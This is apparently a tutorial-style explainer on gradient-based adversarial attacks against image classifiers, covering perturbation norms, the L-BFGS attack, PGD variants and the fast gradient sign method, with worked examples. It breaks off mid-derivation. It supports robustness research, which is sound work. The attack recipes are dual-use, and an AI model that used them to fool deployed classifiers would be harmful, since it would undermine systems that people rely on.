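# Gradient-based adversarial attacks as optimisation methods

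## The problem an attack solves, and the terms needed to follow it

An adversarial example is an input to a trained model that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. The 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, by Mądry and Kolter, shows a picture that an image classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. After they added faint noise, scaled by a factor of 0.005, the classifier labelled the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence. They had computed the noise with an attack, which is a procedure for finding such changes. Researchers published the first attack on deep networks in 2013, and most attacks since then have treated finding the change as an optimisation problem and solved it using the model's derivatives.

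Some people study attacks because they expect real attackers. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, which random testing is bad at revealing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An optimiser that searches for the failure can do far better.

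### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour images, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so x contains 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic controlled by its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The network produces one score per label, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model's answer is the label with the highest probability.

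The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the model does on input x when the correct label is y. Most attacks use the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The change added to x is called the perturbation and written δ, so the adversarial example is x + δ. Mądry and Kolter point out that gradient descent finds both the weights in training and the perturbation in an attack.

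The input gradient, written ∇J, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry for every number in the image. If an entry equals 2, raising the corresponding number in the image by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002.

Backpropagation computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the loss and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. This takes extra memory, because the intermediate results have to stay available for the backward pass. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient of a single number such as the loss takes less than six times as many operations as computing the number itself, and typically two to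 three times as many, however many inputs there are. By comparison, estimating the gradient by changing each input number slightly in turn and rerunning the network would take over three thousand runs for a CIFAR-10 picture.

A training step consists of the same two passes, followed by a change to the weights. An attack step carries the derivatives through to the input and leaves the weights unchanged. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two steps take about the same amount of computation, and its timings support this. Ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 model took 780 minutes. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during training, took 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps for every weight update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues then computed the input and weight gradients in the same backward pass. They reused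 each batch of images eight times and went through the dataset an eighth as many times, which reduced the total to 785 minutes.

An attacker who isn't training anything still has to run a backward pass at every step on every input. With very large models, these passes add up to a lot of computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) treats the backward pass as the bottleneck and replaces it with a linear formula, fitted in advance, that predicts the input gradient from the network's internal state.

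### How large a change is

Without a limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. The usual limit is a budget ε on the size of δ, and size needs a norm. Two matter most here:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number in the image, so an l-infinity budget of ε lets every number change by up to ε at once.

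A common l-infinity budget is 8/255. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of about a hundred attack implementations, uses it as an example of a preset limit. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight levels, and a mid-grey of 128 may end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Moving all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an l2 norm of only 1, but that change is almost 32 times the l-infinity budget.

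*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) attributes the popularity of the l-infinity norm to its allowing the widest range of perturbations for a given ε. The norm does have this property, but evaluators seldom use the same ε for different norms. Carlini and colleagues give a better defence of norms in general. They concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since an attacker could also rotate the image, but value them because they are well defined. They add that a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

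A step of an attack can take the perturbation δ outside the allowed set, and projection then moves it to the nearest allowed point. For an l-infinity budget, projection clips each entry of δ, so entries above ε become ε and entries below −ε become −ε. For an l2 budget, it shrinks δ until its length is ε. If δ = (0.05, −0.02) and ε = 0.03, clipping gives (0.03, −0.02), which points in a different direction from δ, while shrinking gives roughly (0.028, −0.011), which points in the same direction.

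The image's pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. With an l-infinity budget, this only requires more clipping. With an l2 budget, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that clipping to the valid range and then shrinking the perturbation at least produces an allowed point. For most other distance measures, no formula for the projection exists.

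### Two problems

The fixed-budget problem is to raise the loss as far as possible with a perturbation no larger than ε:

maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The smallest-change problem is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. With f(x) for the label the model returns, and assuming that it gets the clean input right:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

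The two formulations have several names. Liang and colleagues call them the max-loss form and the min-radius form, and note that the min-radius form is older. Both have targeted versions, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

Solving the fixed-budget problem shows how badly a model can perform when the perturbation stays within a set limit. Over a whole test set, this gives the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. Solving the smallest-change problem gives each input's distance from a misclassification. Liang and colleagues think these distances are more useful, and often consider robust accuracy at one preset ε a bad measure. Their objection is reasonable because two models can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 even if one fails at 9/255 and the other remains robust up to 16/255. The distances reveal this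 difference, and *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) uses a smallest-change attack in this way to report robustness as a function of the budget.

The fixed-budget problem is easier to solve with gradients than the smallest-change problem. Its objective is the loss, which has a gradient, and its constraints are simple enough to project onto. In the smallest-change problem, the constraint depends on the model's predicted label, which changes in jumps and so gives no gradient to follow. Cinà and colleagues observe that plain gradient descent therefore cannot solve this problem directly.

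The fixed-budget problem also has a weakness, because the loss is only a proxy for a mistake. Suppose a ten-label model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is 1.2, but the answer is still right. If the model instead gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.5, the answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.8.

A solver for the fixed-budget problem can also solve the smallest-change problem by searching over ε, because the smallest budget at which an attack can succeed is, by definition, the size of the smallest change. Cinà and colleagues start the l-infinity search at 1/255 and double ε after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that fails and one that works. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the two. If the true answer were 5.3/255, the attack would fail at 1,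 2 and 4 (in units of 1/255) and succeed at 8. Testing 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 would then use the rest of the ten runs they allow and narrow the answer to a range one sixteenth of a brightness level wide.

With a real attack, unlike a perfect one, the search gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. A success proves that a perturbation of that size exists, but a failure may only mean that the attack missed it. In practice the limit can be close to the smallest one known. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on a scale where 100% means matching, on every input, the smallest perturbation that any attack in their benchmark found. On CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity norm, a fixed-budget attack called APGD, combined with this search, scored 97.5%. The best attack designed for the smallest-change problem, PDPGD, scored 90.8%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, PDPGD scored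 98.2% and APGD 97%.

### Why an attack can get stuck

How much we can trust a failed attack depends on the shape of the loss. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, as with a dome. It is convex if the line never passes below, as with a bowl. A local maximum is an allowed point with no higher allowed point nearby, and a global maximum is one with no higher point anywhere in the allowed set. Every local maximum is also global when the function is concave and the allowed set contains the straight line between any two of its points, as it does under both kinds of norm budget. In that case, an attacker who can't increase the loss by moving to a nearby allowed point has already reached the highest loss in the allowed set.

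The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, is not concave. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found many local maxima scattered widely through the allowed set around a single image. An attack that climbs to one of them may miss a higher one, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low.

### What the attacker can see

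With white-box access, the attacker can compute exact gradients of the target model, usually because they have its architecture and weights. With a surrogate model, the attacker computes gradients on their own model and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to work on another. With query access, the attacker sees only the target's outputs, either scores or labels alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls white-box access a very strong assumption and says the main reason to make it is to test systems against a worst-case adversary.

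### Two algorithms called PGD

PGD stands for projected gradient descent ("descent" because raising J is the same as lowering −J), and papers on attacks use the name for two different algorithms. With Π for projection onto the allowed perturbations and α for the step size, the textbook algorithm repeats

δ ← Π(δ + α · ∇J(x + δ, y))

This is the update that Liang and colleagues print under the name PGD. The attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard repeats

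δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ, y)))

where sign replaces every positive entry by 1 and every negative entry by −1. Most attacks in this family take the sign in some form. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise uses PGD for the sign version.

For example, with a gradient of (0.8, −0.001) and α = 0.01, before projection the textbook step moves the first pixel by 0.008 and the second by 0.00001, while the sign step moves both by 0.01, in opposite directions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, avoid confusion by writing out both updates and labelling one "raw gradient". The safest convention is to keep "PGD" for the attack that uses the sign and starts from a random point, and to call the textbook algorithm the projected gradient method.

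### A classifier with two pixels

A model small enough to work through by hand makes these differences concrete. Let an image have two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, and let the classifier compute the score

z = 4·x₁ − 3·x₂ + b

where b is a constant. The model returns label A when z is 0 or more and label B when z falls below 0. At the clean input z = 0.7 and the correct label is A. Both pixels start well away from 0 and 1, so the valid range never gets in the way.

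The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z into a probability for label A. At the clean input this probability is about 0.67, which gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.40. By the chain rule, the input gradient is about (−1.33, 1.00), which is (−4, 3) multiplied by 0.33. The multiplier varies with the input but the direction does not, so lowering x₁ and raising x₂ always increases the loss. Because the loss rises exactly when z falls, and z is linear, an attack cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global maximum.

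An attacker has to lower z by just over 0.7. Moving the first pixel by one unit changes z by 4, and moving the second by one unit changes z by 3. The split between the two pixels that gives the smallest perturbation depends on which norm is used to measure its size.

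## The first attack (2013): the smallest change, found with L-BFGS

The first attack on deep networks measured the size of a perturbation with the l2 norm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked a wrong label t in advance and posed the targeted smallest-change problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Since the label constraint gives no gradient to follow, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty in the objective:

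minimise c·‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here J(x + δ, t) is the cross-entropy computed as if t were the correct label, so lowering it makes t more probable. The positive number c sets how heavily the size of δ counts relative to the loss. The attack solves this problem for one value of c, checks whether the model returns t for x + δ, and tries another value.

The paper writes the size term as |r|, where r is its name for the perturbation δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) squares the l2 norm when it restates the method. The squared norm is easier to optimise because the plain norm is not differentiable at δ = 0, the clean image.

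### How L-BFGS chooses a step

Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to solve the problem for a given c. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that approximates Newton's method but needs less computation. They also used it to train their smaller networks.

The gradient gives the downhill direction but not how far to move. Newton's method uses the curvature to find the distance. It approximates the objective near the current point with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, then moves to the quadratic's minimum. With a single variable, the step is minus the slope divided by the curvature, so a slope of 6 and a curvature of 3 give a step of −2. With many variables, the curvature is a matrix B of second derivatives, called the Hessian, and the step is −B⁻¹g, where g is the gradient. This matrix is enormous for images. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS attack*, calculate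 that it takes up 144 gigabytes for one colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from gradients that the search has to compute anyway. Let s be the last change in position and d the resulting change in the gradient. BFGS requires its new estimate of B to satisfy the secant condition

B·s = d

With one variable, this makes the curvature equal to the change in slope divided by the distance moved. With many variables, countless matrices satisfy the condition, and BFGS picks one by correcting its previous estimate. In practice it updates an estimate H of the inverse matrix B⁻¹:

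H ← (I − ρ·s·dᵀ)·H·(I − ρ·d·sᵀ) + ρ·s·sᵀ, with ρ = 1/(s·d)

H is as large as B, however. The "L" in L-BFGS stands for "limited-memory", and the method never writes H down. It keeps only the last few pairs (s, d), often ten or fewer, and computes the product H·g directly from them. The procedure runs through the stored pairs twice:

1. Set v = g.
2. From the newest pair to the oldest, compute aᵢ = (sᵢ·v)/(sᵢ·dᵢ) and replace v with v − aᵢ·dᵢ.
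3. Multiply v by (s·d)/(d·d), using the newest pair. This is a rough overall scale for the inverse curvature.
4. From the oldest pair to the newest, compute bᵢ = (dᵢ·v)/(sᵢ·dᵢ) and replace v with v + (aᵢ − bᵢ)·sᵢ.
5. Move in the direction p = −v.

With one variable and one stored pair, v is g·s/d, the slope divided by the estimated curvature. For a CIFAR-10 picture, ten pairs contain 61,440 numbers, while the full matrix contains about 9.4 million.

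A line search then decides how far to go along p. Writing F for the whole objective, it looks for a step size α that meets two requirements, the Wolfe conditions, which *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out in its account of this attack:

F(δ + αp) ≤ F(δ) + β′·α·(g·p)

g(δ + αp)·p ≥ β·(g·p)

with 0 < β′ < 1/2 and β′ < β < 1. Since p points downhill, g·p is negative. The first condition demands that the objective fall by at least a set fraction of what the slope predicts. The second demands that the slope along p become less steep, which makes s·d positive and keeps the next direction pointing downhill. The search tries α = 1 first, because a good curvature estimate already gives the step the right length. Each trial costs a forward and a backward pass.

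Plain L-BFGS cannot keep pixel values between 0 and 1. According to Carlini and Wagner, earlier attacks used L-BFGS-B, a variant that can. At each step, it uses the gradient to identify which pixels should stay at 0 or 1, holds those fixed, and applies L-BFGS to the rest.

All of this needs exact gradients and therefore white-box access. When the step is short, d is a small difference between two large vectors, so a little noise in either can ruin the curvature estimate. L-BFGS also works best when the gradient changes smoothly, as it does in the sigmoid networks on which Szegedy and colleagues ran most of their tests. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

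### The search over c

The two-pixel classifier shows what c does. Its score is z = 0.7 + 4δ₁ − 3δ₂, and the attacker wants label B, which requires pushing z below 0. The cross-entropy for label B is ln(1 + e^z), so with a squared penalty the objective is

c·(δ₁² + δ₂²) + ln(1 + e^z)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives δ = −(p_A/2c)·(4, −3), where p_A is the probability that the model still gives to label A. At the boundary, z = 0 and p_A = 0.5, so c = 12.5/1.4, or about 8.93, and δ = (−0.112, 0.084), which has length 0.14. This matches the distance from the original point to the line z = 0, which is z at that point divided by the length of (4, −3), or 0.7/5 = 0.14.

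L-BFGS gets there quickly. It has no stored pairs at the start, so its first step goes straight down the gradient. If the line search accepts a first step of length 0.1, the slope along the path changes from −3.34 to −0.96, which gives an estimated curvature of about 23.8. The next step has length 0.96/23.8 ≈ 0.04, which brings the total distance to 0.1405.

With c = 1 the best perturbation has length 0.45, and with c = 4 it has length 0.24. Both change the answer but are longer than necessary. With c = 20 the length falls to 0.07, and the answer is still A. The closest adversarial example comes from the largest c at which the answer still changes.

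Szegedy and colleagues describe the opposite search, for the "minimum c>0" at which the model returns the target label. In the two-pixel example every c below 8.93 succeeds, so there is no minimum, and the perturbation grows as c shrinks. Carlini and Wagner also multiply the norm by c, but they correctly describe a search for the value that gives the adversarial example at minimum distance. In their own attack c multiplies the loss instead, so the smallest successful c is the right one to look for. The original wording is probably a slip, since a search in the wrong direction would be unlikely to have produced such small perturbations. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeat the confusion in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, where they multiply the norm by c and then describe trying larger and larger values until the attack succeeds.

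### When the penalty gives the exact answer

If δ minimises the penalised objective for some c, it is the smallest perturbation that reaches its level of loss, because a smaller one with an equally low loss would have a lower total. The two-pixel model predicts label B once the loss for B drops below ln 2, or about 0.69, so finding the c that brings the loss to that level solves the original problem.

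Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would be exact for convex losses but is only an approximation for neural networks. Convexity prevents L-BFGS from settling in a local minimum and ensures that varying c produces solutions at every level of loss. With a network, varying c can skip some levels. Suppose a model with two labels offers perturbations of length 0, 1 and 2 with target losses of 1.1, 0.65 and 0.1. The perturbation of length 1 is the smallest that changes the answer. The search minimises c times the length plus the loss, which gives totals of 1.1, c + 0.65 and 2c + 0.1. The middle total is lower than the first only if c is below 0.45, and lower than the last only if c is above 0.55. No value of c meets both conditions, so the search returns the perturbation of length 2, which is twice as long as necessary.

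Even with a convex loss, the method is not always exact when there are more than two labels. Minimising cross-entropy also lowers the probabilities of labels that the model would not have predicted anyway, which moves the perturbation away from the shortest path to the boundary between the current label and the target.

Carlini and Wagner found that, on a real network, the smallest successful c usually gave a perturbation close to the best they found for any c. It was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. They multiplied the loss by c and used a different loss function. The penalised form is still used as an alternative to the fixed-budget problem, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) presents both.

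### How small the changes were

Most of the experiments used MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which for these images is the l2 norm divided by 28. They reduced six models to 0% accuracy on the training images, with average distortions between 0.058 and 0.14.

Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. The perturbations that brought accuracy to zero were around a fifteenth of that size.

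The attack also worked on AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet photographs. Over 64 images the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness levels. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the paper's randomly chosen examples "ostrich".

Depth was apparently not the cause, since a linear classifier with light weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) needed a distortion of 0.062, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units needed 0.058. The most resistant model, a linear classifier with very heavy weight decay, needed 0.14 but got 20% of clean test images wrong. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy extremely improbable pockets that lie close to nearly every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number, but said they had no deep understanding of how often these pockets occur. The linear classifier's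 result fits poorly with this idea, because the region that a linear classifier assigns to a label has no pockets.

### The first evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model on the adversarial examples made on the others. The table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong, with a row for each model used to make the examples and a column for each model tested. The linear models differ in the strength of their weight decay.

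| Made on | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
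| 200-200 network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Some of these error rates overstate how well the examples transferred. The linear model with the heaviest decay got 22.7% of the first model's examples wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the clean images wrong. Comparisons with noise of the same size are more convincing. Examples made on the middle linear model, with a distortion of 0.1, fooled the 100-100 network 35.9% of the time, while noise of that size never did. The sources that transferred best also had the largest distortions, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the transfer came from a better direction and how much from a larger distortion.

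In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Test images altered to fool one network also fooled a network of the same design, trained on the other half, only 5.9% of the time. When they scaled the same perturbations up from about 0.06 to a fixed size of 0.1, without changing their direction, the rate rose to 43%. Noise of the same size caused errors 2.7% of the time.

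This makes sense for an attack that seeks the smallest change, because it stops just past the decision boundary of the model it attacks, and a second model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the input correctly. Later methods for attacking unseen models usually make the largest change allowed.

### Why first-order methods took over

The main problem with the L-BFGS attack was that it was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared it on a laptop with their own attack, *DeepFool*, which repeatedly treats the model as linear and moves to the nearest boundary. On four MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the L-BFGS attack took from over 2 seconds to over 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds. DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly smaller on all four, so the L-BFGS attack's extra work of estimating curvature and searching over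 c had not produced a better result.

The attack's slowness particularly hindered adversarial training, which Szegedy and colleagues had already tried. They trained a small MNIST network with a regularly refreshed pool of adversarial examples and reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone. The error improved only when they also attacked the outputs of the hidden layers.

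Carlini and Wagner later compared three first-order methods, which use gradients but no curvature, on a penalised problem like the original one. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, which scales each coordinate's step separately, found equally good adversarial examples, with Adam the fastest. The choice of loss function changed the quality of the examples by up to a factor of three. These results suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the choice of optimiser, though they don't prove that curvature is useless, because the comparison left out L-BFGS. Their attack also needed a lot of computation: it tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image. The large savings in computation came from switching to the fixed-budget problem, which has no c to search for and needs only a simple projection.

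### Later uses of curvature and general solvers

In *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) point out that the gap between two of a ReLU network's scores is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Their attack uses no second derivatives. It builds a simple model of this gap and takes the best step within a small radius, where the model is assumed to be reliable. If the real change is more than 0.9 of the predicted change, the radius grows, and if it is less than 0.5, the radius shrinks. The attack matched the perturbation sizes of Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran up to 37 times faster.

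Yao and colleagues also tested a version that uses second derivatives, on networks with a smooth activation function in place of ReLUs. After three steps on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10.7% with second derivatives and 12.5% without. After ten steps, it was 0.44% with them and 0.46% without. They report that the second-order version takes significantly more computation, so a few extra first-order steps look like the better choice.

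Two other methods reduce the memory or computation needed to use curvature. Zhang and colleagues change only a limited number of pixels, those that matter most to the model's decision, which makes the full BFGS matrix small enough to store. They report results comparable to existing attacks that change few pixels. *SORA* (2026), a method for adversarial training, computes the input gradient before and after an attack step and keeps a running estimate of how linear the loss is. The second gradient comes from the same pass that computes the weight gradient. L-BFGS also uses pairs of gradients and the steps between them to estimate curvature.

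Liang and colleagues return most thoroughly to the original approach, with a solver that combines BFGS with sequential quadratic programming. At each iteration, it solves a small quadratic problem to find a direction that both improves the objective and reduces any violation of the constraints. If the violations persist, it automatically lowers the weight of the objective, so the user doesn't have to tune c. Thousands of separate pixel limits would slow the solver down, so Liang and colleagues combine them into a single constraint, which requires the l2 norm of all the violations to be zero. The solver stops when the violations are tiny and no small move would help much. Most attacks stop after a preset number of steps, and Liang and colleagues found that the usual presets often end the search too early.

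On the fixed-budget problem, the BFGS solver was no more effective than APGD and about ten times slower. Liang and colleagues tested both on a CIFAR-10 model that classified 90.8% of clean images correctly, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03. Using cross-entropy, APGD cut the model's accuracy to 69.4%, but the BFGS solver only cut it to 88.7%. They attribute this to the cross-entropy gradient, which grows as the attack progresses and outweighs the constraints. With the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, the two were almost level at 67.7% and 68.2%.

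It did better on the smallest-change problem. For the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, it found an average distance of 12.0 on CIFAR-10, while FAB, a specialised smallest-change attack, found 13.9. The two found nearly equal distances for the l2 and l-infinity norms.

The solver is most useful for distances that have no projection formula. One example is perceptual distance, which compares a network's internal responses to two images. On ImageNet, with the margin loss, the BFGS solver fooled the model on every image while staying within the perceptual budget. Of three attacks designed for that distance, the best succeeded on 97% of images and the one based on projection succeeded on 38.5%.

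## One linear approximation (2014): the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the L-BFGS search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that needs a single input gradient. The method grew out of their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks are too linear, and that linear behaviour in high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

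### Many small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. A perturbation δ changes this output by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the largest increase comes from moving every input number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the output rises by

ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

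The change in the output grows with the number of input values, even though each value changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 (about two and a half brightness levels), the output rises by about 1.5.

Random noise of the same size changes the output much less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and each number moves by 0.01 up or down at random, the output typically shifts by ε·m·√n, or about 0.03. In line with this, Szegedy and colleagues found that noise had to be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to do comparable damage.

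The shift grows in proportion to n only if the average size of the weights stays the same. If larger inputs come with smaller weights, so that the l2 norm of w stays fixed, the shift can still grow, but no faster than √n, so the argument holds in a weaker form.

Extending the argument from linear models to deep networks requires the further hypothesis that deep networks behave almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave linearly because they are easier to train. ReLUs are piecewise linear, and so are maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid networks need careful tuning to keep most units on the nearly straight part of their curve. A perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should therefore work against these networks too.

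### The norm determines the step

Let g be the input gradient at the clean input x. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ

Only the last term depends on δ. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the fixed-budget problem becomes

maximise g·δ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This problem has an exact solution for each of the usual norms.

For an l-infinity budget, g·δ is a sum of terms gᵢ·δᵢ, and each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε without affecting the others. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives FGSM:

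δ = ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

For an l2 budget of ε, g·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points along the gradient and has length ε, so the best perturbation is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues named this the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

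For an l1 budget, changing pixel i by one unit raises the linearised loss by at most |gᵢ|, so the best attack uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|.

In every case the largest achievable value of g·δ is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm, and the other way round, while the l2 norm is its own dual. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, wrote the three solutions as one formula. For a budget in the lp norm, with q chosen so that 1/p + 1/q = 1,

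δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the entries of the gradient keep their relative sizes. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the differences in size disappear, leaving only the signs. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry except the largest shrinks to zero.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, describe the same three steps as steepest ascent, the step of a given size that raises the linear approximation most. The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent only if step size is measured in the l2 norm, and under the l-infinity norm steepest ascent follows the sign of the gradient. FGSM therefore discards only the sizes of the gradient's entries, which don't affect the solution of the linearised problem.

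The solution isn't always unique. If an entry of the gradient is zero, any change to that pixel within the l-infinity budget is equally good, and the usual convention is to leave the pixel unchanged. If two entries tie for the largest absolute value under an l1 budget, the attacker can split the budget between them in any proportion. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) covers these cases in a general treatment of steepest descent.

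### The two-pixel classifier at ε = 0.1

In the two-pixel classifier, the attacker has to push z = 0.7 + 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ below 0, and the input gradient points along (−4, 3). The table gives the best perturbation of size 0.1 under each norm.

| Norm of the budget | Perturbation | Fall in z | Dual norm of (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 7 |
| l2 | (−0.08, 0.06) | 0.5 | 5 |
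| l1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 4 |

The sign step brings z to exactly 0, so any larger l-infinity budget changes the answer. The l2 step leaves z at 0.2 and the l1 step leaves it at 0.3. The distance to the boundary under each norm is 0.7 divided by the dual norm, which gives 0.1 for l-infinity, 0.14 for l2 and 0.175 for l1.

The sign step goes further because an l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a longer move. The sign step has an l2 length of 0.141, and a step of that length along the gradient would lower z by 0.707, slightly more than the sign step does. Scaling the gradient to fit the l-infinity budget would give (−0.1, 0.075), which leaves part of the budget unused in the second coordinate and lowers z by only 0.625.

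Cevher's lecture slides, *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning*, show that one step of the textbook projected gradient method from the clean input equals FGSM if the step size is large enough. Here the gradient is about (−1.33, 1.00). A raw-gradient step with α = 1 exceeds the ±0.1 budget in both pixels, and clipping gives (−0.1, 0.1), the same perturbation as FGSM.

### Where the single step is exact

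The two-pixel classifier is a logistic regression model, in which a linear score passes through the logistic function. FGSM gives the worst possible l-infinity perturbation for any such model, although its linear approximation of the loss can still be inaccurate. In the two-pixel example, the approximation predicts a rise in loss from 0.40 to 0.64, but the loss reaches 0.69. This error doesn't affect the choice of perturbation, because the gradient points in the same direction everywhere.

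If the labels are y = 1 and y = −1 and the score is w·x + b, the worst loss within the budget is

ln(1 + e^(ε·‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x + b)))

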